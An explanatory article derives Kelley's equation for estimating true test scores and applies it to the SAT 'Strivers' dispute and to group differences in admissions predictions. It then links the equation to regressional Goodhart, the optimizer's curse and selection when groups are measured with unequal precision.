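# Kelley's paradox and regressional Goodhart

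## Test scores, true scores and Kelley's equation

Kelley's paradox and regressional Goodhart are two consequences of judging people or things by imperfect measurements. Kelley's paradox, which the statistician Howard Wainer named in 2000, is that two people with the same test score should get different estimates of ability if they come from groups with different averages. The researchers Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim set out the category of regressional Goodhart, in which anyone who chooses by an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Both follow from one equation in the theory of mental tests, but only Kelley's paradox changes which candidate someone should choose.

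A pupil who sits two versions of the same examination will usually get two different marks. Test theory treats each mark, called the *observed score* (x), as the sum of a true score and an error. The *true score* is the average the pupil would get over endless repetitions of equivalent tests, and the *error* is the difference between the observed score and the true score on a given day. Lee and Harris (2025) are careful to point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that a true score defined this way does not necessarily reflect ability. If a mathematics test is wordy and weak readers lose marks on every version of it, this lowers their true scores. Specialists treat this as a problem with the test's validity rather than as error.

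*Reliability* (ρ) is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, and runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can observe a true score, so reliability can't be calculated directly from this definition. Under the usual assumptions, however, it equals the correlation between scores on two parallel versions of the test, which can be calculated from real data, as Brennan (2012) sets out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. It also equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores, which is why many texts write it as ρ².

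### Estimating a true score

When someone scores 130 on a test with an average of 100, the best estimate of their true score is below 130. Errors average zero over one person's repeated tests, but they average above zero among people who scored 130, because that group includes more people who had a good day than people who had a bad one.

Truman Lee Kelley, who was at Stanford University in the 1920s, gave the correction in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), a book that soon became a classic in education, according to his obituary, *Truman Lee Kelley*. With μ for the mean of the group the person comes from, Kelley's equation is:

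estimated true score = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ

To derive it, suppose that true scores in the group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ, that errors follow another with mean zero, and that the two are independent. Let σ² be the variance of observed scores. By the definition of reliability, true scores then have variance ρσ² and errors have variance (1 − ρ)σ². A person with true score T gets the observed score x only if the error is exactly x − T. So among all the people who score x, the share whose true score is T is proportional to how common T is, times how probable that error is:

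exp[−(T − μ)² / (2ρσ²)] × exp[−(x − T)² / (2(1 − ρ)σ²)]

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is quadratic in T, so the product is again a bell curve, with its mean at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero locates the peak:

(T − μ) / (ρσ²) = (x − T) / ((1 − ρ)σ²)

Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in T gives T = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ. The same quadratic gives the variance of the curve, ρ(1 − ρ)σ². Its square root, σ√(ρ(1 − ρ)), is the standard error of estimate, the typical distance between the estimate and the person's true score. Normality makes the algebra easy, but even without it, Kelley's equation is still the best straight-line prediction of true scores from observed ones.

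At ρ = 0 the scores are pure noise, and everybody gets the same estimate, the group mean. At ρ = 1 there is no error, and the estimate equals the observed score. Real tests fall in between, and the estimate is a weighted average of the person's observed score and the group mean, which the tester knew beforehand.

On a test with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8, the variance of 225 splits into 180 for true scores and 45 for error. A score of 130 gives an estimated true score of 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124, with a standard error of 15 × √0.16 = 6. The observed score lies one standard error above the estimate, so only about 16 per cent of people who score 130 have a true score of 130 or higher. By the same arithmetic, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 76.

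Stark explains the intuition in *The Regression Effect*. A score of 130 could come from a person with a true score of 136 and six points of bad luck, or from one with a true score of 124 and six points of good luck. Good and bad luck of that size are equally probable, but with these figures, true scores near 124 are about seven times as common as true scores near 136.

Brennan is still wary of the equation and lists bias among its drawbacks. If a person with a true score of 130 took the test endlessly, their observed scores would average 130, while their Kelley estimates would average 124. But Kelley estimates are right on average across people with the same observed score. That makes them the better choice for a tester who has to act on a single score, with an average squared error of 36, against 45 for the raw score.

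Kelley estimates describe a whole group less well, because they vary less than true scores do. In the example, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 15, the true scores 13.4 and the estimates 12. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, simulated a 20-question test with a reliability of 0.714 and a pass mark of 12, and worked out how often two parallel versions would agree on whether a person passes. The correct figure was 77.5 per cent. Treating observed scores as true scores gave 80.2 per cent, and treating Kelley estimates as true scores gave 74.9 per cent. Replacing ρ in the equation with its square root, which gives the estimates the same spread as true scores, gave 77.6 per cent.

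### Regression toward the mean

The estimate of 124 is also the best forecast of the person's score on a second, equivalent test, because the new error averages zero. People picked for scoring 130 will therefore average 124 next time, although their true scores have not changed. This is *regression toward the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for extreme scores to lie nearer their group's mean when measured again.

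Regression toward the mean needs no force to produce it, but Francis Galton, who gave the phenomenon its name, looked for one in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He compared the heights of some 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying the women's heights by 1.08 and averaging each couple into a "mid-parent". On average, children deviated from the average height by only two-thirds as much as their mid-parents. Galton argued that a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is that of the population, and that this ancestry dilutes the parents' contribution.

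But Galton also read the same table from children to parents, and found that the mid-parents deviated by only one-third as much. A man three inches above average typically had parents one inch above it. Dilution by ancestors cannot explain this, since parents do not inherit from their children. The two fractions differ because a mid-parent is an average of two people, and averages vary less than individuals. Galton's explanation was that people of middling height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the son of fairly ordinary parents than of very exceptional ones. The same reasoning works in both directions. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls it a point "not about genetics but about statistics".

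Senn's own example uses simulated blood pressure rather than heredity. He generated readings for 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The average and spread were the same both times, and the correlation between the two sets of readings was just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people were above the usual threshold for high blood pressure. On the second, their average had fallen by more than two points. A clinic that called back only those patients would see an improvement. It would miss the people whose rise from normal to high blood pressure kept the overall distribution the same.

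Horace Secrist, a statistician at Northwestern University, probably put more effort into this mistake than anyone else. He spent about a decade collecting figures on firms in dozens of trades and published them in 1933 as *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. He grouped firms by their standing in the first year and followed the group averages, which drew together over time. He mistook this for a real tendency and concluded that competition was making firms mediocre.

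The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book that year. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) quotes the core of his review, which is that the same data would have shown the lines diverging if Secrist had sorted the firms by their standing in the last year. A force acting on the firms could not depend on which year was used to sort them, so the sorting produced the pattern. Hotelling wrote that the real test of convergence is whether the variance among individual firms falls over time.

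Secrist protested, and Hotelling (1934) answered with a short theorem. It applies to any quantity whose variance stays the same from year to year, with a correlation r between one year and the next. If the relation is linear and individuals are grouped finely by their first-year values, the variance among the group averages in the second year is r² times what it was in the first. This requires no convergence. Hotelling wrote that demonstrating it by years of work on business ratios was like proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns. In the test example r is 0.8, so the variance among group averages drops from 225 to 144. The total stays at 225 because some members of each group move up and others down, which creates a variance of 81 within the groups.

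Friedman retold the story because able economists were still making the mistake. A 1989 book on productivity and a favourable review of it had both argued that rich countries were converging, citing a chart on which countries with low productivity in 1950 grew faster up to 1979. Friedman plotted the same growth rates against productivity in 1979, and the relation almost disappeared outside Japan and the United States. The countries do seem to have converged, but the evidence for it is the falling spread among individual countries, which is Hotelling's test. That test assumes that measurement error is constant, so better record-keeping alone could make the spread shrink, a point Friedman credits to the economist Moses Abramovitz.

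### Predicting a different outcome

So far the quantity to be estimated has been the true score on the test itself, or a second score on an equivalent test. Employers and universities usually want something else, such as performance in a job or a degree course. The form of the prediction stays the same but the weight changes. With both quantities on standardised scales, meaning in standard deviations from their own means, the weight is the correlation between the test and the outcome:

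predicted outcome = r × test score

Stark gives an example with married couples, supposing a correlation of 0.7 between spouses' IQs. IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A woman with an IQ of 150 is 3⅓ standard deviations above the mean, so the best guess is that her husband is 0.7 times as far above it, with an IQ of 135. The best guess for the wife of a man with an IQ of 135 is 124.5. This is not 150 because the first prediction is for couples in which the wife has an IQ of 150, while the second is for all couples in which the husband has an IQ of 135.

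*Some examples of regression towards the mean* (Bland and Altman, 1994) gives the general rule that the weaker the correlation, the stronger the regression. A test's correlation with an outside outcome is usually well below its reliability. If the test's errors are unrelated to the outcome, this correlation equals √ρ times the correlation between true score and outcome. At a reliability of 0.8, the true score itself would have to correlate at about 0.89 with the outcome for the predictive weight to reach 0.8. Job performance and degree results depend on much that no test covers, and are themselves measured with error.

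Suppose the correlation is 0.5. A person who scored 130, two standard deviations above the mean, is then expected to be one standard deviation above the mean on the outcome. If the outcome is measured on the same scale as the test, that is 115, whereas Kelley's equation gave 124 for the true score. Using the reliability in place of the correlation therefore produces forecasts that are much too high for high scorers. The two can differ widely. In a wordy mathematics test, for example, the reading load may raise reliability, because good readers benefit from it every time, without helping to predict who becomes a good engineer.

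### What the equation takes for granted

The derivation assumes that error is unrelated to the true score, but Lee and Harris note that in practice the typical size of the error varies from one score level to another. For example, if a test draws 20 questions at random from all possible questions, the standard deviation of the error is about 2.2 questions for someone who knows half the answers and 1.3 for someone who knows nine-tenths. The straight-line relation behind Kelley's equation still holds exactly in the model that Brennan and Lee simulated, which has errors of this kind. However, a single standard error, like the 6 in the earlier example, is an average that is too large for some people and too small for others.

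The equation also needs a known reliability, and the figure in a test manual may be the wrong one. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know how stable candidates' rankings would be with new questions on another day, but computes reliability from a single sitting. That calculation misses the variation between days and so overstates reliability. An overstated ρ in Kelley's equation leaves the estimate too close to the observed score. Reliability also depends on who takes the test, because it is the true-score share of the group's variance. An error variance of 45 gives a reliability of 0.8 in a group with a standard deviation of 15, but only 0.55 in a group with a standard deviation of 10.

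The last requirement is a known group mean, but statistics alone cannot settle which group to use. Everyone belongs to many groups, such as a school, a town, an age group and a sex. Brennan objects that a person therefore has, in theory, as many Kelley estimates as groups. If the tester uses one mean and one reliability for everyone, the choice of group doesn't affect the ranking, because the equation applies the same linear formula to every score and keeps the scores in order. If the tester uses separate means for separate groups, the ranking can change.

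## Kelley's paradox and the evidence from admissions tests

Two people each score 100 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One comes from a group with a mean of 90 and the other from a group with a mean of 110. By Kelley's equation, the first has an estimated true score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98, and the second 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102. This is Kelley's paradox, and it arises even though the test is equally accurate for both groups. A score of 100 is above the first group's mean, so it reflects good luck more often than bad. In the second group, the reverse is true. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15, about 63 per cent of people who score 100 in the first group did better than their true scores, compared with 37 per cent in the second.

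The gap between the two estimates is (1 − ρ) times the difference between the group means, whatever score the two people share. Here it is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. At a reliability of 0.9 it would be 2 points, and at 0.5 it would be 10.

A tester who ignores group membership will fit one line to everybody. If the two groups are equally large, mixing them adds 100 to the variance of both observed and true scores, because each group mean lies 10 points from the overall mean of 100. The best single line has a slope of 280/325, or 0.86, and predicts a true score of 100 for someone who scores 100. That is 2 points too high for the lower-scoring group and 2 too low for the other. For the lower-scoring group, the error grows with the score. At 130 the line predicts about 126, but members of that group who score 130 have true scores averaging 122. Across all its members, the group's predictions are 1.4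 points too high. Specialists call this *over-prediction*, meaning that predictions for a group are on average higher than what it goes on to achieve. If the lower-scoring group is a small minority, the common line is almost the same as the majority's own, and the over-prediction approaches the full 4 points.

### The Strivers dispute

Many people have the opposite intuition, that a score is worth more when the person had more to overcome. In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT college admissions test, was building an index on that principle. *ETS Creating Demographic Index for SAT* (Hoff, 1999) describes a plan to compare each student's score with the average for students from similar backgrounds, in versions with and without race. Hoff reports that white students averaged 1055 out of 1600 on the combined SAT that year and Black students 856. *SAT Officials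 at Odds On 'Strivers' Research Project* (Manzo, 1999) describes "strivers" as students who scored between 1000 and 1190 and beat the average for their background by at least 200 points.

Anthony Carnevale, the ETS vice-president in charge, told the *Wall Street Journal* that with a Striver who gets 1000, "you're looking at someone who really performs at a 1200" (quoted in Salon's *The test that took over*, 1999). The Harvard sociologist Nathan Glazer agreed in the *New Republic* that such a student is probably stronger than the unadjusted score indicates.

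A Striver with 1000 comes from a background that averages 800 at most. With a mean of 800 and a reliability of 0.9, Kelley's equation gives 980. To give Carnevale's figure of 1200, the equation would need a reliability of 2 (2 × 1000 − 1 × 800 = 1200), but reliability cannot exceed 1. In *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Statistics*, Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown (2007) thought a Striver's 1000 was more likely to mean about 950.

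Carnevale can be read more charitably. GBH (2022) describes the tool as an estimate of the higher score that disadvantaged students would have received without the obstacles they faced. Later grades cannot directly refute this estimate, because it concerns a life without those obstacles. Even so, 1200 is slightly too high. If removing the obstacles raised the whole group's mean from 800 to 1000, a Striver's expected advantage over the group would be 0.9 × 200 = 180 points, for a score of 1180. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, objected that colleges want to know how well students will do as they are, rather than as they might have been.

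Alan Zaslavsky, a statistician at Harvard, connected the two readings in a reply to Wainer's original column. A runner who has kept level with unburdened rivals while carrying weights should beat them once the weights come off. The average for runners carrying weights is then the wrong mean to regress toward, because the runner no longer carries them. Likewise, if college removes a Striver's disadvantages, the forecast should be nearer 1180 than 980, but if the disadvantages follow the student to college, Kelley's 980 is more accurate. Which mean a selected person regresses toward is therefore an empirical question that the equation cannot settle.

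The index never got past its early stages. Gaston Caperton, the new president of the College Board, which sponsored the SAT, told Manzo that it created "excuses in low expectations". Carnevale later said in Education Week (2019) that colleges "freaked out" at the news and the Board shut the project down.

### How students with equal scores went on to perform

William Bowen and Derek Bok, former presidents of Princeton and Harvard, had already published relevant figures in *The Shape of the River* (1998), a book in favour of affirmative action. At the selective colleges they studied, Black students ranked about 25 percentile points lower in their class than white students with the same SAT scores. Salon reports that the scholar Abigail Thernstrom cited the book against Carnevale at the time.

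A larger ETS study, *Student Group Differences in Predicting College Grades* (Lewis, McCamley-Jenkins and Ramist, 1994), used records from 38 colleges and more than 46,000 students. It fitted prediction equations common to all groups, then averaged the errors within each group. Equations that used only high school grades predicted Black students' college grades about 0.35 of a point too high, where a full point is the difference between a B and a C. With SAT scores alone the error was 0.23, and with both predictors it was 0.16. This is roughly what Kelley's paradox predicts, because two imperfect measures contain more information about a student than one, which leaves less for group membership to add.

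Wainer and Brown added data from medicine, matching about 22,000 people who took the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) between 1993 and 1995 to their later results on Step 1 of the US medical licensing examination. Among students with equal MCAT scores, Black students scored about ten points lower on Step 1 than white students. The two groups' regression lines were roughly parallel, and Wainer and Brown presented the gap as an example of what Kelley's equation describes.

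Later studies have mostly agreed about race. *Differential Prediction in the Use of the SAT and High School Grades* (2017) reports that the literature often finds over-prediction for minority students. On social background, John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) examined first-year grades at several of the most selective US colleges in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*. They found that admissions test scores did not under-predict the performance of students from less advantaged backgrounds. We would expect under-prediction if the disadvantages that had held those students back stopped doing so when they reached college.

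As a forecast of college grades, Carnevale's 1200 therefore adjusted the score in the wrong direction. It is less clear that Kelley's equation explains why.

### How much can measurement error explain?

In 1999, the average SAT scores of Black and white students differed by 199 points. At a reliability of 0.9, measurement error alone would put the estimated true scores of Black and white students with equal SAT scores about 20 points apart, or a tenth of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is about 200. Even if true SAT scores completely determined college grades, grades would differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.08 of a grade point if the standard deviation is a typical 0.8. The over-prediction from SAT scores in the 38 colleges was nearly three times as large. Because the real correlation with grades is far from perfect, measurement error would explain even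 less of it.

Wainer and Brown's figure of 950 has the same problem. With a reliability of 0.9, an observed score of 1000 yields 950 only if the group mean is 500, and no large group of SAT takers has a mean near 500. A mean of 800 would also yield 950 if the reliability were 0.75, but the SAT's reliability is higher than that.

A lower weight is available if one uses the correlation between the test and the later outcome, and for the licensing data this is what Wainer and Brown put into the equation. It changes what the equation assumes. Let the two groups differ by d₁ standard deviations on the admissions test and by d₂ on the outcome, and let the correlation within each group be r. Each group's regression line passes through that group's own averages. At equal test scores, the lower-scoring group therefore falls short on the outcome by:

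d₂ − r × d₁

When the outcome is a second sitting of an equivalent test, the gap between the groups on the outcome (d₂) must equal their gap on the test (d₁), and the correlation r is the test's reliability ρ. The shortfall is then (1 − ρ) × d₁, as in Kelley's equation. The two gaps can differ when the outcome is a degree or a licence. With a correlation of 0.5 and groups one standard deviation apart on the test, the shortfall is half a standard deviation if the groups are equally far apart on the outcome, and zero if they are half as far apart. If they are closer than that, the test under-predicts the lower-scoring group's outcomes.

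In the medical data, a line built from each group's own average on the licensing examination will fit that average whatever the cause of the gap, so a good fit is no evidence for Kelley's explanation. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to take the group means from the MCAT alone, convert them to the licensing scale, and predict the distance between the lines before looking at the results.

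Another set of licensing figures allows a similar rough check. In research by the National Board of Medical Examiners, reproduced in The Sheriff of Sodium's *USMLE Step 1* (2019), Black examinees scored 16.5 points and Hispanic examinees 12.1 points below white examinees on Step 1, after adjusting for age, citizenship and first language. Adding MCAT scores and college grades to the model cut both gaps to about 5 points. If differences in what those predictors measure caused the whole gap, adjusting for a measure with reliability ρ would leave 1 − ρ of it. The remaining 5 points would then imply a reliability of about 0.7 from the Black–white gap and 0.6 from the Hispanic–white gap. Both look low for a long examination combined with years of grades, and the same predictors should give the same value for both gaps. Measurement error probably explains some, but not all, of the remaining difference.

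Other causes could explain the rest. Students with equal test scores may have had different schooling in ways the test misses, or may face different conditions at college, such as money worries or an unwelcoming department. Colleges may also accept weaker essays or school records from one group, whose members will then tend to do worse than others with the same test score. The Sheriff of Sodium raises a further doubt about the outcomes used to judge the tests, since researchers defend the MCAT partly because it predicts Step 1 scores, and defend Step 1 partly because MCAT scores explain the gaps in Step 1 scores. If both tests reflect social advantage, their agreement doesn't show that either is fair.

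Some lower-scoring groups also go against the pattern. In the 1990s women averaged lower SAT scores than men, yet studies consistently found that common equations under-predicted women's college grades. The 2017 article notes similar signs for students with limited English, whose disadvantage on the test may shrink as their English improves. These cases come closest to Zaslavsky's runners. Measurement error pushes toward over-prediction in every lower-scoring group, but other factors can outweigh it.

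### Bright children from poor homes

The same problem affects British research on social mobility. An influential 2003 study by Leon Feinstein reported that children from poor families who were ahead at 22 months fell behind initially weaker children from better-off families before age five. John Jerrim and Anna Vignoles argued in 2013 that regression toward the mean probably produced this pattern.

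In *What happens to bright 5-year-olds from poor backgrounds?*, Jerrim and Palma Carvajal tried to separate the artefact from any real decline. They used a survey of children born in the UK in 2000 to 2002, averaged five tests taken at ages three and five, and called the top quarter high achievers. Of these, 1,392 came from the richest quarter of families and 389 from the poorest. To correct for Kelley's paradox, they first estimated each child's true ability from the equation, using the mean of the child's income group as μ. They then multiplied the difference in estimated ability between rich and poor high achievers by the strength of the link between ability and the later outcome, and subtracted the result from the raw gap in that outcome. They did this for reliabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, because nobody knows the true figure for tests of such young children.

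At the middle value for reliability, the two groups scored almost equally up to age 11. By 14, the poorer children were 0.56 standard deviations behind on a vocabulary test. At 16, about 40 per cent of them got an A or A* in mathematics, against 65 per cent of the richer children, and a gap of 17 percentage points remained even at a reliability of 0.5. Errors in tests taken before the age of six should already have shown up at seven, so they are a poor explanation for a gap that opens in secondary school. The poorer children's attitudes to school, behaviour and mental health worsened over the same years. This evidence suggests that their disadvantage persists and may grow. The study had lost 43 per cent of its original children by age 17, and the correction assumes that errors are unrelated to ability, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

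### Over-prediction from a fair test

Over-prediction doesn't prove that a test favours the lower-scoring group, though some psychologists read it that way. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts explain why in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, which distinguishes two definitions of an unbiased test. Under *prediction invariance*, people with the same score go on to do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. Under *measurement invariance*, people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group. The psychometrician Roger Millsap had shown that when groups differ in ability, a test can almost never satisfy both definitions.

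The test in the opening example has measurement invariance but not prediction invariance. The tester would have to subtract 5 points from every score in the lower-scoring group to make the two prediction lines coincide. Borsboom and colleagues think it is unreasonable to define bias so that this altered test counts as the unbiased one, and they prefer measurement invariance. They add that the verdict can reverse when the regression is run in the other direction, as it did with Galton's parents and children. Among people with equal college grades, the minority may have lower test scores, which would suggest that the test is biased against them.

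But measurement invariance doesn't make selection equally accurate for both groups. Suppose a college wants people with true scores above 100 and admits everyone with an observed score above 100. In the higher-scoring group, it admits 91 per cent of the suitable candidates, and 94 per cent of those it admits are suitable. In the lower-scoring group, the figures are 80 and 72 per cent. Suitable people in that group tend to be only just above the line, where a little bad luck can make them fail, and many unsuitable people are just below it, where a little good luck can make them pass. The lower-scoring group can fairly object that more of its suitable candidates are rejected, and the higher-scoring group that more of those admitted from the other group are unsuitable. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that this effect may account for some of the over-prediction in studies of minority students.

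To admit 91 per cent of suitable candidates from the lower-scoring group, as it does from the other group, the college would have to reduce the lower-scoring group's pass mark to about 96. But to give borderline candidates from both groups the same estimated true score, it would have to raise that pass mark to 105, so it cannot do both.

### Which group?

Brennan's objection, that a person has a Kelley estimate for each group they belong to, also applies to the Strivers index. ETS was considering 14 background factors, and a student could qualify as a Striver if the formula included race but not if it left race out. Manzo also describes an index under trial in Indiana that compared students only with others at their own high school. Each of these estimates would be right on average for the group it was based on.

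If accuracy is the only aim, the best μ is the expected score of people who share every known characteristic that helps to predict the outcome. In practice the tester soon runs short of data, because a narrow group has few members and its mean is uncertain. Scores in narrow groups also tend to vary less, which lowers the test's reliability and gives the mean more weight. If the standard deviation in the lower-scoring group were 10, the reliability would be 0.55, and the estimate for a score of 100 would be 95.5 instead of 98.

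Accuracy is not usually the only aim, however. Wayne Camara of the College Board told Manzo that better measures of individual potential were needed, "not based on what group they are in". Better measurement reduces the problem. Averaging two equivalent tests with a reliability of 0.8 gives a combined reliability of 0.89, and the gap between the estimates for equal scores falls from 4 points to 2.2. With five tests, it is less than 1 point. More testing of the same kind would not remove a gap that comes from schooling or conditions at college.

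## Regressional Goodhart and what it shares with Kelley's paradox

The admissions dispute was about comparisons between groups, but measurement error also affects a chooser who ignores groups and takes whoever scores highest. Discussions of this problem often start from *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. People now usually state the law more loosely, as a warning that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

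Garrabrant proposed in December 2017 that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave simple models of them. In each, the chooser wants some *goal* (G) but can only select by a *proxy* (M). In *regressional Goodhart*, the simplest, anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches values of the proxy so extreme that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In *causal Goodhart*, the chooser changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them. In *adversarial Goodhart*, other people with their own goals exploit the chooser's reliance on the proxy.

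### The shared equation

The 2018 model of regressional Goodhart is one line long:

M = G + normal noise

As with test scores, a candidate with a large M has probably had some good luck, so G will tend to be smaller than M. The model does not specify how G varies among the candidates, and without that nobody can calculate how much smaller. Suppose that G follows a normal distribution, and that the noise averages zero and is independent of G. This is then the model behind Kelley's equation, with different letters:

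| Test theory | Goodhart model |
|---|---|
| observed score, x | proxy, M |
| true score, T | goal, G |
| error, x − T | noise, M − G |
| group mean, μ | average of G among the candidates |
| reliability, ρ | variance of G divided by variance of M |
| estimated true score | expected G, given M |

The expected goal is therefore:

expected G, given M = ρM + (1 − ρ)μ

(Manheim and Garrabrant use μ for the average of the noise. If that is not zero, the chooser has to subtract it from M first.)

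The rest of M is noise, which averages (1 − ρ)(M − μ) among candidates with the same M. Each extra point on the proxy thus brings, on average, ρ points of goal and 1 − ρ points of noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the earlier example, a score of 130 included an average of 6 points of noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not mention Kelley, and the case for linking the two ideas rests on their shared formula. Other works come close to making the link through the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. Gwern Branwen's catalogue *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* lists Kelley's paradox alongside the optimizer's curse. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat the optimizer's curse as the more common name for regressional Goodhart.

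### When the top scorer is not the best choice

When all candidates share the same mean and reliability, the top score overestimates the goal value, but no other candidate has a higher expected goal value. Garrabrant therefore advised a chooser who faces only regressional Goodhart to pick the option with the largest proxy value. Lewis (2014) reached the same conclusion about basketball in *Why the tails come apart*. The best players are not the tallest, but someone who knows only the heights of two people should still bet that the taller one is the better player.

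The top scorer can be the best choice even though someone else is probably a better candidate. Suppose one person scores 130 and ten people score 120 on a test with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.8. The first has an estimated true score of 124 and each of the others 116, all with a standard error of 6. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the ten has a true score of about 125 on average. There is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of them is truly better than the person who scored 130. But the chooser does not know which one, and picking any particular one of them would give a lower true score on average than picking the top scorer.

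Kelley's paradox can change the choice itself. Take the two groups from the earlier example, with means of 90 and 110 and a reliability of 0.8. A candidate from the lower group who scores 104 has an estimate of 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 90 = 101.2. A candidate from the higher group who scores 100 has an estimate of 102, and is the better choice despite the lower score. To come out ahead, the candidate from the lower group needs a lead of more than:

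(1 − ρ)/ρ × (difference between the group means)

Here that is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. At a reliability of 0.9 it would be 2.2 points, and at 0.5 it would be 20 points, which is the whole distance between the groups.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and the errors in their estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the top option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. A close relative in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the contractor who most underestimates the cost of a job tends to win it.

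This disappointment cannot be negative on average if the estimates are unbiased. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its estimate must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. The best option's excess averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the errors. The excess for the option with the highest estimate must therefore average zero or more.

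The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck then decides the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* after fixing an error in their simulation. The disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share their errors, because a wrong assumption that inflates every estimate equally does not affect which option is chosen.

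Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior distribution for the true values, using Bayes' rule. With normal distributions and independent errors, this gives each option its own Kelley estimate. In the example with three equal options, all the variation is error, so the reliability is zero and the corrected estimate of each option is the mean, which is its true value.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse means the naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer is deciding badly. That is true if the estimates are equally precise. Smith and Winkler also considered options with different levels of uncertainty, for which the naive ranking can be wrong too. With a common mean of 100, a candidate who scores 130 on a measure with a reliability of 0.5 has an estimated true score of 115. Another who scores 120 on a measure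 with a reliability of 0.9 has an estimated true score of 118, and is the better choice. The first candidate would have needed to score more than 136 to rank higher.

### Groups measured with unequal precision

Scores can also be more accurate for one group than for another. Recruiters, for example, may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad. People with equal scores then get different estimates, as in Kelley's paradox, but this is not quite the same paradox because the groups can have equal means.

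Suppose that two groups are equally large and equally able, with true scores that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both. The test has a reliability of 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other. Within each group, the expected goal rises steadily with the score, by 0.9 per point in the first and 0.1 in the second. For a chooser who ignores group membership, the picture is very different:

| Score | Share of candidates at this score who come from the precisely measured group | Expected goal |
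|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.48 |

A candidate who scores 3 has, on average, a lower true score than one who scores 1. The imprecisely measured group has a much wider spread of scores, so it supplies nearly all the very high ones, and those scores are mostly luck. A stricter pass mark can therefore lower the average true score of those who pass. People who score above 0 have an average true score of 0.50. Raising the pass mark to 1 lifts the average to 0.66, but at 2 it falls to 0.57 and at 3 it is back to 0.50. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, found a similar pattern in simulated firms whose luck was lasting and occasionally extreme.

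Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, analysed this kind of selection, where groups have the same distribution of quality and differ only in how precisely the chooser can judge them. They proved that a chooser who ignores groups and takes fewer than half of the candidates will select too few from the precisely measured group. They also proved that selecting the same share of each group always raises the average quality of those selected, compared with ignoring groups, even though people usually defend this rule as fair despite some loss of quality.

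In the example, a pass mark of 2 admits about 15 per cent of all candidates, and 90 per cent of those admitted come from the imprecisely measured group. If the chooser fills the same number of places with an equal share of each group, the average true score of those admitted rises from 0.57 to 0.99.

Ranking everyone by their Kelley estimates does better still, with an average of 1.13. Emelianov and colleagues point out more generally that a chooser who knows the variances can use them, and that equal shares may then bring no further gain. But under this ranking, a candidate from the precisely measured group gets in with a score of 0.67, while one from the other group needs 6. The selection rates are 26 and 3 per cent, although the groups are equally able. Members of the second group could fairly complain that they lose places because the test measures them poorly.

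### Is it Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) argues that regressional Goodhart does not belong under Goodhart's law. Suppose that taller basketball players are better on average across the whole range of heights. A coach who picks by height will miss some excellent shorter players, but height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among the rest. On this view, regressional Goodhart describes only the unavoidable loss from using an imperfect measure, while Goodhart's law is about failures beyond that loss.

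Manheim replied that the 2018 paper and some later work had already conceded such points or dealt with them, but did not explain why regressional Goodhart in particular should count as a Goodhart effect. The paper concedes in a footnote that its categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. However, it defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy. We can check regressional Goodhart against that definition.

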